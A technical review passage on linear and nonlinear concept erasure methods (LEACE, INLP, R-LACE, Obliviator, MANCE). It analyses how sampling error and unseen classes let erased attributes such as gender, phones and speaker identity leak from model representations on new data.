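Estimating between-class variance from accuracy is less precise with 39 classes than with two, because the estimate depends on how common each phone is. If the classes are Gaussian, an accuracy of 29.6 percent implies a between-class variance of roughly 2, about 65 times the prediction. That variance corresponds to about 14,000 independent frames, or one for every 1.3 seconds of audio.

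Part of the gap exists because neighbouring frames are nearly copies of each other. If each phone lasted ten frames, the fitting set would contain 90,000 spoken phones. Counting each phone once would raise the predicted variance to 0.31, which is still only about 15 percent of the variance implied by the probe's accuracy.

New speakers could explain the rest. The eraser was fitted on 40 speakers, and the probe was trained and tested on 40 others. The overall sound of a voice mostly cancels in the differences between phone means, but speakers also differ in how they pronounce particular phones. For example, one person's "r" may be unusual while their "s" is ordinary. These differences in pronunciation do not cancel, and recording more speech from the same people won't average them out, so the effective number of samples per phone for this part of the variance is 40.

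Suppose that a fraction ρ of the variance within each phone comes from quirks specific to one speaker and one phone. Both groups of 40 contribute, because the means of the new speakers' phones also contain those speakers' quirks. The residual then has a variance of about 2ρ/40 in each of the 730 remaining dimensions, or about 36ρ in total. To produce the measured leakage, this total has to reach 2, which requires a ρ of about 6 percent. That isn't an extreme assumption, although nobody has measured ρ for these vectors.

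The theory does agree with another result from the same experiments, in which Naowarat and colleagues repeated the analysis at every layer of HuBERT. Deeper layers encode phones more strongly, as shown by the accuracy of a probe on the phone subspace, but phone leakage stayed largely stable across layers. The residual formula predicts this pattern because leakage stops depending on a concept's strength once that strength is large. Speaker quirks of a similar size in each layer would also produce it.

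### Face photographs

The formula matches the measurements most closely on the CelebA photographs in the study by He and colleagues. In each of 85 attribute pairs, they erased one attribute, such as blond hair, eyeglasses or a big nose. The other attribute stands for the permitted task and is not used to fit LEACE.

The vectors came from four image models. CLIP and SigLIP learned to match images with their captions. DINOv2 learned by self-distillation, in which a network trains on targets produced by a copy of itself. MAE learned to reconstruct hidden parts of an image.

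The in-sample linear probe scored 0.5, as guaranteed. On new people, a linear attacker averaged between 0.538 and 0.554 over the 85 pairs, depending on the model.

The formula requires the share of the data used to fit the eraser. The main experiment used 161,840 images, and each fit received about 93,000 of them, or 121 per dimension. The reference AUROC is 0.55 for an attribute present in half of the images, 0.56 for one present in a fifth of them, and 0.62 for one present in a twentieth, the lowest share that He and colleagues allowed.

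The attacker had about 23,000 images from which to learn the direction of the residual. Accounting for this finite sample lowers the expected AUROC to 0.52 for the balanced attribute, 0.53 for the attribute in a fifth of the images, and 0.55 for the rarest. The measured averages are near the upper end of this range. For an attribute in a fifth of the images, they imply a squared residual between 1.4 and 2.1 times the predicted value of 0.051.

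This modest excess is about the size expected from correlation among the roughly 20 photographs of each person, which adds noise to both the eraser's and the attacker's estimates. For an attribute that stays the same in all of a person's photographs, the measured averages would result if between 4 and 14 percent of the variance were shared among that person's images.

Other attributes, such as smiling or an open mouth, change from photograph to photograph, so a person's face shifts both classes and its effect mostly cancels. If the correlation explanation is right, stable attributes should leak more than changeable ones that are equally common. The published averages pool all the pairs, so they do not show whether this is true.

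A small neural network trained on the same erased vectors reached an AUROC between 0.863 and 0.903, so a low score from a linear probe does not mean that the photographs are safe to share. Estimation error accounts for a minor part of the information left in these vectors, and a linear probe misses almost all of the rest.

Some linear leakage would remain even with perfect estimates. He and colleagues also gave a second linear attacker the permitted label, for instance whether the person smiles, and measured how well it predicted the erased attribute among people with the same label. For CLIP, the attacker's score averaged 0.579 overall and 0.619 in the third of attribute pairs with the strongest association. Equal means over everyone do not imply equal means among people who smile, so this attacker's success reflects both sampling error and signal that LEACE was not meant to remove.

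### Measuring the residual through the task

The linear attack figures for the chest radiographs also come from an attacker who knows the permitted label, here whether the lung has collapsed. After LEACE, this attacker reached 0.606 with vectors from RAD-DINO, a model trained on radiographs. It reached 0.608 with DINOv2 and 0.588 with BiomedCLIP, a model that matches medical images with text.

For an attacker without the diagnosis, the formula's prediction is very close to the measured result. Each fit used about 11,100 images, or 14 per dimension, and 7.4 percent of them show a chest tube, so the squared residual is about 1.0. The reference AUROC is 0.76, and an attacker with about 2,800 training images should reach 0.61. The agreement is mostly luck, because the measured attacker also benefits from the signal within each diagnosis that survives even perfect erasure. Fitting the eraser on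 the images to be released lowers the attacker's AUROC, which indicates that sampling error accounts for part of the leakage.

He and colleagues derived a formula for the harm to an associated task, and it gives a cleaner check that involves no attacker. Here the formula covers the part of the loss in detecting collapsed lungs that comes from pairs of patients who differ in tube status. It assumes equal means, so the actual loss should be smaller if the means are still unequal on new patients.

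The measured loss was smaller for all three image models.

| Model | Predicted loss in AUROC, assuming equal means | Measured loss in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | 0.153 | 0.128 |
| DINOv2 | 0.144 | 0.115 |
| BiomedCLIP | 0.148 | 0.110 |

For RAD-DINO, the researchers then measured the remaining difference between the means of the classifier's scores and put it into the formula. The prediction error fell to 0.002.

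Their Gaussian simulation from the second section shows the same behaviour under controlled conditions. It varied how strongly the task and the concept were associated, the angle between their directions, and how many extra random directions the eraser deleted. With 625 samples per dimension, the prediction was off by at most 0.011 in every setting. With about 31, it overestimated the loss until the researchers inserted the measured residual.

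The residual formula gives a reference AUROC for balanced classes of 0.52 in the large simulation and 0.60 in the small one, so the failure appears where the theory predicts. The radiographs, with 14 samples per dimension, fall in the same regime. CelebA, with 121 samples per dimension, had prediction errors of only 0.002 to 0.003, but this is weak evidence of near-perfect erasure because the average loss was only 0.011 to 0.014.

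These checks support the theory because, unlike a probe's score, they show that the means differ on new data and that the size of the difference accounts for a separate, measurable effect. The simulated samples are also independent and come from one distribution, which may not be true of the biographies and speech frames.

### Sorting the possible causes

The next table compares the cases. The predicted residual comes from the formula with the raw sample count. The implied residual comes from the probe's measured score, assuming Gaussian classes and independent samples for the probe. Both residuals are between-class variances for phones and squared mean differences in the other rows.

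| Case | Fitting samples per dimension | Predicted residual | Implied residual | Implied divided by predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face attribute present in 20 percent of images | 121 | 0.051 | 0.07 to 0.11 | 1.4 to 2.1 |
| Gender, pretrained BERT | 333 | 0.012 | 0.23 | 19 |
| Gender, fine-tuned BERT | 333 | 0.012 | 0.98 | 81 |
| Phones, HuBERT | 1,170 | 0.031 | about 2 | about 65 |

Leakage did not fall as samples per dimension rose across these cases. The photographs have the fewest samples per dimension and fit the formula best, while the speech frames have the most and leak about 65 times as much as it predicts. Differences between datasets therefore outweigh the effect the formula describes. In the BERT and HuBERT experiments, n and d give only a lower estimate of the leakage, and someone who used the frame count to calculate how much data they needed would have badly underestimated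 it.

The implied residuals depend on the classes being Gaussian, so some of the excess could come from classes that are not. The shape of the classes does not affect the length of the residual, but it can change a probe's accuracy for a given difference in means. One score in the first section identified gender very well with no difference in means.

Shape alone is unlikely to explain the probe's accuracy on the biographies, because a logistic probe trained to optimality ignores a score whose mean is the same in every class. The probes of Naowarat and colleagues seem to behave this way in practice, since their accuracy fell to exactly the majority share in the overfitting setup. For the probe to beat the majority share on the biographies, the class means in its training set must have differed, though shape could have exaggerated the effect of a small difference. In the simulation by He and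 colleagues, heavy-tailed or skewed noise barely changed the errors, which stayed between 0.002 and 0.004, but that simulation tested the loss on the task and not the leakage.

The previous section's unbiased estimate of the residual would settle this for the biographies without new data. Computed on the 137,713 biographies in the validation and test sets, the estimate would have a standard deviation of about 0.002 if the true squared residual is 0.012. A result near 0.01 would mean that the sampling formula is right and that the shape of the classes inflates the accuracy. A result near 0.2 would mean that the class means in the training set differ from those in the other sets by more than sampling noise.

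Refitting on fewer biographies would help to tell sampling noise from a lasting difference between the sets. With a quarter of the training set, the sampling part of the squared residual would quadruple, from 0.012 to 0.048, while the part due to a lasting difference would stay the same. If a lasting difference explains the rest of the implied squared residual in pretrained BERT, the total would rise only from 0.23 to about 0.26. A rise to nearly 0.9 would mean the cause was sampling noise, from far fewer effective samples than the biography count suggests.

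Experiments on speech have to vary the number of frames and the number of speakers separately. An eraser fitted on 20 speakers with 15 minutes each sees as many frames as one fitted on 40 speakers with seven and a half minutes each. If pronunciation quirks cause the leakage, the eraser fitted on 20 speakers should leak clearly more. If repetition within the recordings causes it, the two should leak about equally, and halving the recording time of all 40 speakers should noticeably change the leakage.

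## Erasing a concept when the new data contain unseen classes

Gender, profession and phones each have a fixed list of classes, so the fitting set and the new data contain the same ones. Speaker identity has no such list, so a researcher may fit an eraser on recordings of 40 people and then apply it to other people. Faces and languages pose the same problem. In these cases the fitting set contains only a sample of the classes from a much larger population, as well as a sample of examples from each class. More recordings of the same 40 people reduce the error in those people's means but add no information about anyone else.

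### Why more examples of the same classes do not help

LEACE deletes only the directions in which the K fitted class means differ, which span at most K − 1 dimensions. A new class can differ from the fitted ones in any direction.

Suppose the vectors have three coordinates and the fitting set contains two speakers, with means (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0). The eraser deletes the first coordinate. If two new speakers have means (0.5, 0.8, 0) and (−0.2, −0.6, 0), the eraser maps these to (0, 0.8, 0) and (0, −0.6, 0), which leaves them 1.4 apart. A thousand more hours of speech from the two original speakers would help estimate their means more precisely, but the eraser would still delete only the first coordinate.

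The general case follows from the definitions. Work in coordinates where the within-class covariance is the identity, and suppose that the class means are independent draws from a population with covariance matrix B. The trace of B is the population's between-class variance. Let Q be the projection onto the directions that the eraser deletes. After erasure, two new classes with means μ_a and μ_b differ by (I − Q)(μ_a − μ_b), and the average squared length of this difference is

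$$2\,\mathrm{tr}\bigl((I-Q)B\bigr).$$

The trace in this expression is the between-class variance that the fitted classes leave out, or equivalently the average squared length of the part of a new class's deviation from the population mean that lies outside the fitted span. As the number of examples grows with K fixed, Q converges to the span of the K true means and the left-out variance converges to a fixed value, while the residual from noisy means, which is proportional to d/n, goes to zero.

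The share of variance left out depends on how many directions the class means vary in. If they vary equally in r directions and not at all in the rest, K classes cover (K − 1)/r of the variance, or all of it once K − 1 reaches r. Forty speakers would cover all of it if r were 39, 39 percent if r were 100, and 5 percent if r were 768. Real voices probably vary strongly in a few directions and weakly in many more. The left-out variance is then at least the sum of all but the K − 1 largest eigenvalues of B, however the K speakers are chosen.

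### Forty speakers, then 1,172

In the HuBERT speaker experiment of Naowarat and colleagues, the probe scored 79.9 percent before erasure and 77.4 percent after they deleted 40 random directions. When they fitted LEACE on the same data as the probe, the score fell to 2.7 percent, the floor. When they fitted LEACE on 40 speakers, the probe scored 54.4 percent on 40 others.

The paper reports two figures for the same result, 54.4 percent in the table that compares the five erasers and 75.6 in the table that compares the fitting sets. The lower figure is almost certainly right. The other two mean-based erasers leak 54.3 and 54.4 percent, and in theory all three should nearly agree. The row with 75.6 also lists a phone error of 90.0 percent after erasure, compared with 12.5 in the first table. An error that high would mean that deleting 40 directions had wiped out the speech sounds. The 75.6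 probably belongs one row down, as the accuracy of a probe that reads only the deleted directions when the eraser and the probe share their data. Naowarat and colleagues describe that accuracy as near-optimal, which fits 75.6 but not the 54.5 printed there.

If we assume that the 40 speakers are Gaussian with the same covariance, equally common and about equally far apart, we can convert accuracy into a rough between-speaker variance. The accuracies of 79.9 percent before erasure and 54.4 percent after correspond to variances of about 9.5 and 5.1, so more than half of the variance between the new speakers survived. Noise in the 40 fitted means is too small to explain this. With 900,000 frames, the residual formula predicts a variance of 0.03, or 0.3 if nine frames in ten were redundant.

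Naowarat and colleagues also fitted LEACE on 1,172 speakers from a much larger part of LibriSpeech. The means of 1,172 people can span all 768 dimensions, and an eraser that removes their whole span then deletes the entire vector. Lin, Wu and Jung (2026), in *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models*, treat LEACE as undefined in such cases and skip them. Naowarat and colleagues instead limited the deleted space to M directions and varied M.

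With the larger set of speakers, leakage at M = 40 fell from 54.4 to 39.7 percent. By the same conversion, about 36 percent of the between-speaker variance was left, compared with 54 percent when the eraser was fitted on only 40 speakers. The larger set also contains many more hours of audio, but the calculation above suggests that the extra audio per person mattered little. Most of what remains at M = 40 therefore lies in directions that no 40-dimensional eraser could cover, however many speakers it was fitted on.

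Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023) reached a more optimistic conclusion in an earlier paper, *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*. They averaged each speaker's frames, found the main directions along which those averages vary, and deleted those directions. They concluded that the method also removes information about unseen speakers. For their largest model, deleting directions computed from 251 speakers reduced a linear probe's accuracy on 40 new speakers from 99.6 to 34.5 percent, but guessing gives about 2.5 percent. The probe still scored 17.7 percent when the directions came from the same 40 speakers, perhaps because the averages and the probe did not use exactly the same frames.

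### What each extra direction costs

Deleting more directions hides new speakers better, but some of those directions also contain information about phones. The table shows Naowarat and colleagues' results for the eraser fitted on 1,172 speakers. The variance column gives the conversion described above, and the last column gives the error of a probe given only the deleted part of the vector.

| Directions deleted | Speaker accuracy (%) | Between-speaker variance left, calculated (%) | Phone error after erasure (%) | Phone error from the deleted part alone (%) |
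|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9 | 100 | 12.2 | |
| 40 | 39.7 | 36 | 12.4 | 89.0 |
| 100 | 23.8 | 20 | 12.6 | 83.9 |
| 200 | 15.4 | 11 | 13.2 | 73.5 |
| 300 | 11.3 | 7 | 14.0 | 60.5 |
| 400 | 8.7 | 4 | 15.2 | 44.9 |
| 500 | 6.9 | 3 | 17.1 | 30.2 |
| 600 | 5.3 | 1 | 21.3 | 19.0 |
| 700 | 3.7 | under 1 | 36.6 | 13.9 |
| 768 | 2.7 | 0 | 92.1 | 12.2 |

Erasing the first 200 directions lowers speaker accuracy to 15.4 percent and raises phone error by only one point. Erasing 700 directions instead of 500 lowers speaker accuracy by only another 3.2 points and more than doubles the phone error. Speaker accuracy reaches the floor only when the whole vector is erased.

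Some of this decline would happen with any deletion, since a probe does worse with fewer inputs. In the random baseline, a probe trained on 40 random directions identifies the speaker 7.5 percent of the time and the phone 57.7 percent of the time. A probe trained on the 68 directions that remain after deleting 700 identifies the speaker 3.7 percent of the time and the phone 63.4 percent of the time. These 68 directions contain less speaker information than the 40 random ones, even though there are more of them, so the deleted directions are well chosen even when 700 are removed.

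Phones remain identifiable after hundreds of directions are deleted, for at least two reasons. Liu and colleagues found that the main speaker directions in their largest model are nearly at right angles to the main phone directions, with an average cosine of 0.13 between a top speaker direction and the closest phone direction. Kamper, van Niekerk and colleagues (2025), in *LinearVC*, found that rotating a speech model's vectors is enough to convert one voice into another, and suggest that the content of speech occupies a low-dimensional subspace. The last column of the table also shows redundancy. When 500 directions are deleted, 70 percent of phones can be identified from the deleted part alone, and 83 percent from the other 268 directions.

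The number of fitted speakers limits how far one can follow this curve. When fitted on 40 speakers, LEACE can delete at most 39 directions. With 251 speakers, Liu and colleagues found that deleting more than about 50 directions did little more to hide new speakers, and the vectors began to do worse on a test of how well they distinguish speech sounds. They suspect that the weaker directions were overfitted to the 251 voices.

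The phone error understates the damage to other uses of the vectors, because Naowarat and colleagues did not test how removing half of the dimensions affects emotion or intonation. The speaker accuracy also understates the privacy risk, because the probe classifies one 20-millisecond frame at a time, while a recording usually contains hundreds of frames from one person. If the noise in ten frames is independent, averaging them makes the between-speaker variance ten times as large relative to the noise. At 500 directions, this would raise the accuracy from 6.9 percent to about 32 percent.

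### What "removed" can mean

For an open set of classes, linear guardedness requires every class in the population, including those absent from the fitting sample, to have the same mean after erasure. If the eraser multiplies vectors by A, this condition is ABAᵀ = 0, by the same reasoning as in the first section. When the class means vary in every direction, even slightly, only A = 0 satisfies it. An exact guarantee for speaker identity would therefore require deleting everything, so a useful eraser can only have a weaker guarantee.

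One such claim concerns only the people in the fitting set. Lin and colleagues erased personal identity from the vectors of three models for EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, using four datasets of 17 to 65 people. Before erasure, a linear probe identified the person with a balanced accuracy of 59 to 99.5 percent. Afterwards it scored below chance in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, for example 0.0 percent with 36 people, where chance is 2.8 percent. As described earlier, scores below chance are the sign of an eraser whose fitting data include the probe's test data.

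That design is reasonable for studying a fixed cohort. Lin and colleagues used it to test whether identity interferes with other information, and found that erasing identity improved the detection of mental arithmetic by 6 to 12 points in their main experiment. But if the eraser used the test subjects' identities, the result does not show that erasure would help a new patient as much.

A stronger claim concerns people outside the fitting set, and its meaning depends on what data an attacker has. The probe of Naowarat and colleagues corresponds to an attacker with labelled recordings of the people to be identified. *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking* (2026), another EEG study, makes this condition explicit by reporting identity linkage only where a reference set exists for the candidate subjects. For people held out of the attacker's training, it claims only that attributes of their brain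 signals leak. A service that stores vectors of its enrolled users already has a reference set for them.

An attacker without labelled training data for a person can try to tell whether two recordings come from the same speaker. Researchers call this speaker verification and measure it by the equal error rate, the error at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally frequent. Guessing gives 50 percent. Srivastava, Bellet and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy-Preserving Adversarial Representation Learning in ASR*, trained a speech recogniser to hide the identities of 251 speakers from an adversarial classifier. Speaker classification accuracy on new utterances from those speakers fell from 46.3 to 2.5 percent. On 29 other speakers, the equal error rate fell from 23.1 to 19.6 percent, so verification became slightly easier.

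The experiment does not isolate the effect of unseen classes, because the eraser was a trained network and the test changed both the speakers and the attacker's task. Srivastava and colleagues list the number of training speakers as one possible cause, and the adversary's training in classification rather than verification as another. Still, the closed-set score alone would have supported a claim of privacy that the open-set test contradicts.

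Verification has weaknesses too. In the protocol described in *Improving the Speaker Anonymization Evaluation's Robustness to Target Speakers with Adversarial Learning* (2025), an attacker trains a speaker recogniser on anonymised speech, then compares anonymised recordings with others whose speakers it knows. According to *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (2026), high error rates in such tests can result from attackers that generalise poorly. When stronger attackers tested seven anonymisation systems, the error rates fell substantially for all seven and the systems' ranking changed. An attacker also learns from a sample of speakers, so it can overfit to them just as an eraser can.

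The problem changes when information about a new class is available at the time of editing. If someone knows which frames belong to a new speaker, they can subtract that speaker's average, as O-LEACE does when the concept is speaker identity. Ruggiero, Testa and colleagues (2025), in *Eta-WavLM*, need no speaker names or labels. They use a separate, pretrained network to summarise any voice as a vector, predict the speech model's vectors from that summary by linear regression, and subtract the prediction. They fitted the regression on the full LibriSpeech training set and tested it on ten speakers outside that set. A classifier's accuracy at identifying the speaker fell from 82.3 to 55.7 percent, where guessing would give about 10 percent. The subtraction removes only what the summary predicts linearly, and the remaining vectors still contained information about the speaker.

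## Iterative and nonlinear erasers on held-out data

LEACE has a formula that removes every linear trace of the concept from the fitting set. For erasers without a formula, researchers measure how well some function of the vectors predicts the concept on the fitting set, edit the vectors to weaken that prediction, and repeat. Such an eraser can leak on new data because the fitting set was small, because the loop stopped too early, or because the measure missed some kind of signal.

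### INLP deletes one classifier direction per round

Each round of INLP trains a linear classifier for the concept and deletes the direction of its weights, θ, from every vector. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* describes a version that runs for a fixed number of rounds, k, and so removes k directions. The researcher can also stop when a newly trained classifier no longer beats the majority share.

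In the four-biography example, INLP's first classifier has direction (−1, 1), and deleting it leaves the class means (1, 1) apart. The medical woman is then at (1.5, 1.5), the medical man at (0.5, 0.5), the legal woman at (−0.5, −0.5) and the legal man at (−1.5, −1.5), so a second classifier still gets the gender of three of the four right. Its direction is (1, 1), the only one left, so deleting it moves every biography to (0, 0). INLP needed two rounds and destroyed the profession information, whereas LEACE deleted one direction and kept that information.

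With a least-squares classifier, the first round of INLP deletes the direction S⁻¹δ̂, where S is the covariance matrix and δ̂ is the difference between the class means of the fitting set. After k rounds, INLP has deleted the space spanned by S⁻¹δ̂, S⁻²δ̂, and so on up to S⁻ᵏδ̂. The class means coincide once that space contains δ̂. The number of rounds needed is the number of distinct eigenvalues of S among the directions in which δ̂ has a component. If all directions had the same variance, one round would be enough. In real vectors practically no two eigenvalues are equal, so exact removal takes d rounds and deletes everything. Researchers stop earlier, when the remaining signal is too weak for the classifier to detect.

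The calculation concerns only the fitting set, so sampling error can't explain why INLP needs many rounds. Shauli Ravfogel, the first author of the INLP and R-LACE papers, has also found in practice that INLP has to remove many dimensions even for the training set. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* proves that INLP does not find the smallest set of directions for linear regression.

Sampling error still enters every round of INLP through its direction, θ = S⁻¹δ̂. Errors in S affect this direction, but they do not affect which direction LEACE deletes. With 768 dimensions, 10,000 balanced samples and Gaussian classes two standard deviations apart, noise makes up about 14 percent of the squared length of θ, measured in coordinates where the within-class covariance is the identity. That share rises to about 59 percent if earlier rounds have reduced the separation to half a standard deviation,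 so the directions deleted in late rounds mostly reflect noise in the fitting set.

These errors do not average out over the rounds, because every round uses the same samples. If INLP runs until the class means of the fitting set are equal, the residual identity from the second section applies to it as well as to LEACE. The probe can still use d − k directions, so the squared residual is about (d − k)/(np(1 − p)). After 20 rounds in this example, it would be 0.30, compared with 0.31 for LEACE. If INLP stops before the means are equal, the signal it has not removed adds to this residual.

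Checking the stopping rule on validation data does not solve the problem if the classifiers train on the fitting set. Testing a probe on held-out data does not help for the same reason if the probe was trained on the fitting set.

### R-LACE searches for the direction LEACE computes

In R-LACE, the game between a linear predictor and a projection, the user must choose the number of deleted directions in advance. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* recommends the smallest number that maximises the predictor's loss. The set of projections is hard to search because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. R-LACE therefore searches the larger set of symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and have a fixed sum, which contains all such averages. After each gradient step, it moves the matrix back to the nearest member of this set.

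For linear regression, deleting the covariance between the vectors and the label solves the game exactly. For two classes and a logistic predictor with a constant term, the equivalence in the first section implies that the predictor's loss reaches that of the best constant only when the class means are equal. The only single direction whose deletion makes them equal is δ̂. An exact solution would therefore leave the same linear leakage as LEACE, and an inexact one would add optimisation error, which more data would not remove.

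### What the nonlinear erasers minimise

Nonlinear erasers are designed to defeat probes such as neural networks. Obliviator minimises a measure of dependence called the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). A kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two vectors, implicitly defines a list of functions of a vector. HSIC sums the squared covariances of these functions with the label. If the list contains only the coordinates, HSIC is the squared length of the cross-covariance, which LEACE sets to zero. With a Gaussian kernel the list is infinite, and the true HSIC is zero only if the vectors and the concept are statistically independent.

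Each round of Obliviator has two stages. First, a small neural network learns to transform the vectors so that their sample HSIC with the concept falls while their HSIC with the original vectors stays high. If task labels such as profession are available, the network also learns to preserve the vectors' dependence on them. The second stage approximates the kernel's functions with 1,500 random functions. Among their combinations that have zero sample covariance with the concept, it keeps those most closely related to the information to be preserved. The values of the kept combinations are the input to the next round. According to *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, the rounds repeat until probes score close to the majority share.

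Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, use a probe's gradient instead. They train a neural network to predict the concept and compute, for each vector, the direction in which the network's prediction changes fastest. They keep only the part of this direction along which neighbouring unedited vectors vary, because they expect edits outside it to damage other information. They then move each vector by at most a tenth of its average distance to those neighbours. They repeat this for 60 rounds and train a new network every eight, so the method uses eight networks in succession, all trained on the same samples.

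The strongest variant, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and then deletes the two directions in which the classes' covariances differ most. Avitan and colleagues think about 7,000 examples are enough to estimate these directions stably. That is plausible if a few directions dominate the variance, as they often do in language models. But if the true variance were 1 in every direction, the sample covariance of 3,600 vectors with 5,376 dimensions would have a variance of almost 5 in some directions, so the largest apparent differences between the classes could be noise.

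### Why zero dependence on the sample is weaker evidence

When an eraser is fitted to a sample, measuring no dependence in that sample is less convincing if the list of functions is richer. A richer list means more averages to estimate from the same n samples, and the eraser can cancel each average together with its error. If the eraser were fixed in advance, a richer list would make the result more convincing, because it would rule out more ways of predicting the concept.

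Earlier kernel methods erase linearly in the space of the kernel's functions, so their leakage on new data is easy to calculate. For vectors with 768 independent coordinates, the coordinates and all products of two coordinates give 296,064 functions. Suppose that, after each function is rescaled to variance 1 within a class, the class means lie two standard deviations apart. By the formula for weak signals in the second section, deleting the mean difference estimated from 10,000 balanced samples leaves about 97 percent of the squared separation on new data, compared with 7 percent when only the 768 coordinates are used. In both cases, the measured difference on the fitting set is zero.

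Gaussian kernels reduce the problem by giving little weight to functions that change abruptly. The Obliviator paper explains that the method needs smooth functions because very complex ones can show a dependence in a finite sample even when none exists. It also reports that narrower kernels, which allow more complex functions, can make the erasure more aggressive by picking up these spurious dependencies. The drawback of smoothness is that a probe may use a function to which the kernel gives almost no weight.

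Even with a good kernel, the sample HSIC would be positive if the vectors and the concept were independent. Each sample covariance would be a small random number, and the sum of their squares would be on the order of 1/n. A loop that pushes the sample HSIC below that level is removing accidental patterns.

Mutual information captures every kind of dependence, so using it would avoid the choice of functions. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) defines perfect erasure as zero mutual information between the erased vectors and the concept. It notes that estimating mutual information from finite samples is challenging, and works with theoretical bounds instead of optimising an estimate. The simplest estimate uses the frequencies in the sample. If the sample has 10,000 different vectors and two balanced labels, each vector occurs once and so determines its label. The estimate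 is then one bit, the maximum, even if a coin toss assigned the labels.

In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train an autoencoder whose encoder is the eraser. The decoder is trained to rebuild the original vector from the erased vector and the concept label. The training loss adds the reconstruction error to the sample HSIC between the erased vector and the concept. They prove that perfect reconstruction and independence in the population together guarantee that no nonlinear probe can recover the concept and that the erased vector keeps as much other information as possible. They note that training uses finite-sample estimates and may not reach those conditions.

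### Who fitted, trained and tested on what

Avitan and colleagues compared several erasers on 39 text settings, which paired 13 language models with three concepts: gender in the biographies, sycophancy, and the safety of a model's answers. They set a limit for each eraser, such as a loss of at most five points of accuracy on a control task like predicting profession. They reported the round within that limit whose probe accuracy was closest to the majority share.

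The table reports their results at the five-point budget, averaged over the settings within that budget. The IGBP eraser repeatedly trains a nonlinear probe and moves the vectors to the probe's decision boundary.

| Eraser and study | Data for the eraser | Data for the probe | Test data | Result on the test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions of one logistic regression, similar to a first INLP round (Naowarat and colleagues) | 255,710 biographies | 39,369 others | 98,344 others | Linear probe: 98.7 percent for gender, against 99.1 without erasure |
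| INLP (Avitan and colleagues) | 7,200 examples | No separate set described | 2,400 others | Nonlinear probe: 13.7 points above the majority share |
| IGBP (same study) | 7,200 examples | No separate set described | 2,400 others | 9.4 points above |
| Obliviator (same study) | 7,200 examples | No separate set described | 2,400 others | 4.0 points above |
| MANCE++ (same study) | 7,200 examples | No separate set described | 2,400 others | 0.0 points above |
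| Obliviator (*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*) | Not stated; the split follows earlier papers | Not stated | Not stated | Strongest of ten nonlinear probes: close to the majority share |

The table omits R-LACE because, according to Naowarat and colleagues, R-LACE's developers trained the probe on the eraser's fitting set. The Obliviator figure of 4.0 is uncertain because another table in *MANCE* lists Obliviator as within the budget in only 13 of the 39 settings, with no leakage in those 13.

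Avitan and colleagues use another 2,400 examples to decide when to stop training the probes, but they mention no separate examples for the training itself, so the probes presumably trained on the 7,200 examples used to fit the erasers. If so, a probe that scores above chance on the test set must have learned a signal that the eraser left in its own fitting set. The 13.7 points for INLP would then reflect incomplete erasure, which is unsurprising because INLP is linear and the probe is nonlinear.

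A score of zero under this arrangement does not rule out a large sampling error. The models have 896 to 5,376 dimensions. At 7,200 balanced samples, the strong-signal formula gives a squared residual of 0.5 to 3.0 after LEACE, which corresponds to a reference AUROC of 0.69 to 0.89. MANCE++ starts with LEACE, and its later rounds learn from the same 7,200 examples, in which this residual does not appear.

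Choosing the best round by test accuracy also lowers the reported leakage. For a balanced concept, the standard error of accuracy on 2,400 examples is about one point. If all 60 rounds truly leaked two points and their errors were independent, the best one would typically appear to leak about 0.1 points. The errors are correlated because every round uses the same test examples, so the actual bias is smaller.

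One result in *MANCE* shows that the probe sometimes misses signal. For gender in the Gemma 3 12B model, it scored 53.9 percent after LEACE, exactly the majority share. When Avitan and colleagues deleted further directions from those vectors, it scored 60.6 percent. Deleting directions cannot add information, so the first score understated what the vectors contained. *Obliviator* reports a starker case from tests of a simpler eraser. Neural-network probes scored at chance on the erased vectors, while a support vector machine, which classifies a vector by its similarity to training examples, reached about 80 percent. Reducing the number of dimensions brought the neural networks to about the same accuracy. The paper concludes that their chance scores came from failed training rather than successful erasure.

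The CelebA photographs provide even weaker evidence. Avitan and colleagues fitted each eraser on 1,200 images and tested it on 300. They count a probe as at chance if its accuracy is within half a percentage point of the majority share. That margin is only 1.5 images, while the standard error for a balanced attribute is almost three points.

### Does any study isolate the sampling error?

None of these results isolates finite-sample leakage for a nonlinear eraser. Obliviator's developers report near-chance gender prediction for several models, including Llama 3.2 1B, on a biography dataset whose training set is about 35 times as large as the 7,200 examples in *MANCE*. *MANCE* reports 15.8 points of leakage for the related Llama 3.2 3B, but it also limited the damage to profession accuracy and used vectors from a different layer, so the difference cannot be attributed to sample size alone.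 If its probes were trained on the fitting set, the 15.8 points cannot be sampling error.

An Obliviator experiment varied the composition of the fitting data. It used tweets labelled by sentiment and by the author's race, as inferred from dialect, and increased the correlation between the two labels. When race was erased until probes predicted it with 55 percent accuracy, sentiment accuracy was 74.5 percent with no correlation, and 57.8 percent when 80 percent of the happy tweets came from one group and 80 percent of the sad tweets from the other. The paper attributes the loss to a biased estimate of the dependence. But the experiment did not vary the number of samples, and a stronger correlation makes it harder to erase race without losing sentiment even with unlimited data.

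Simai and colleagues cite held-out dependence tests as well as nonlinear probes in support of their eraser. A dependence test on new samples checks a fixed encoder, so it avoids the circularity of training a probe on the fitting set. Its result still combines sampling error with any signal that training failed to remove. Separating the two would require the refitting test suggested earlier for LEACE, fitting the same eraser on, for example, 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 samples while keeping the probe's separate training and test sets the same.

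## Ways to reduce leakage on new data

For a two-class concept, sampling error leaves a squared residual of about (d − 1)/(np(1 − p)) on new data. Researchers can shrink it by collecting more labels, balancing the classes or releasing fewer dimensions. They can also fit the eraser on the vectors they plan to release, which makes the class means exactly equal on those vectors. A certificate gives an upper limit on leakage that holds with a stated probability, but it does not reduce the leakage.

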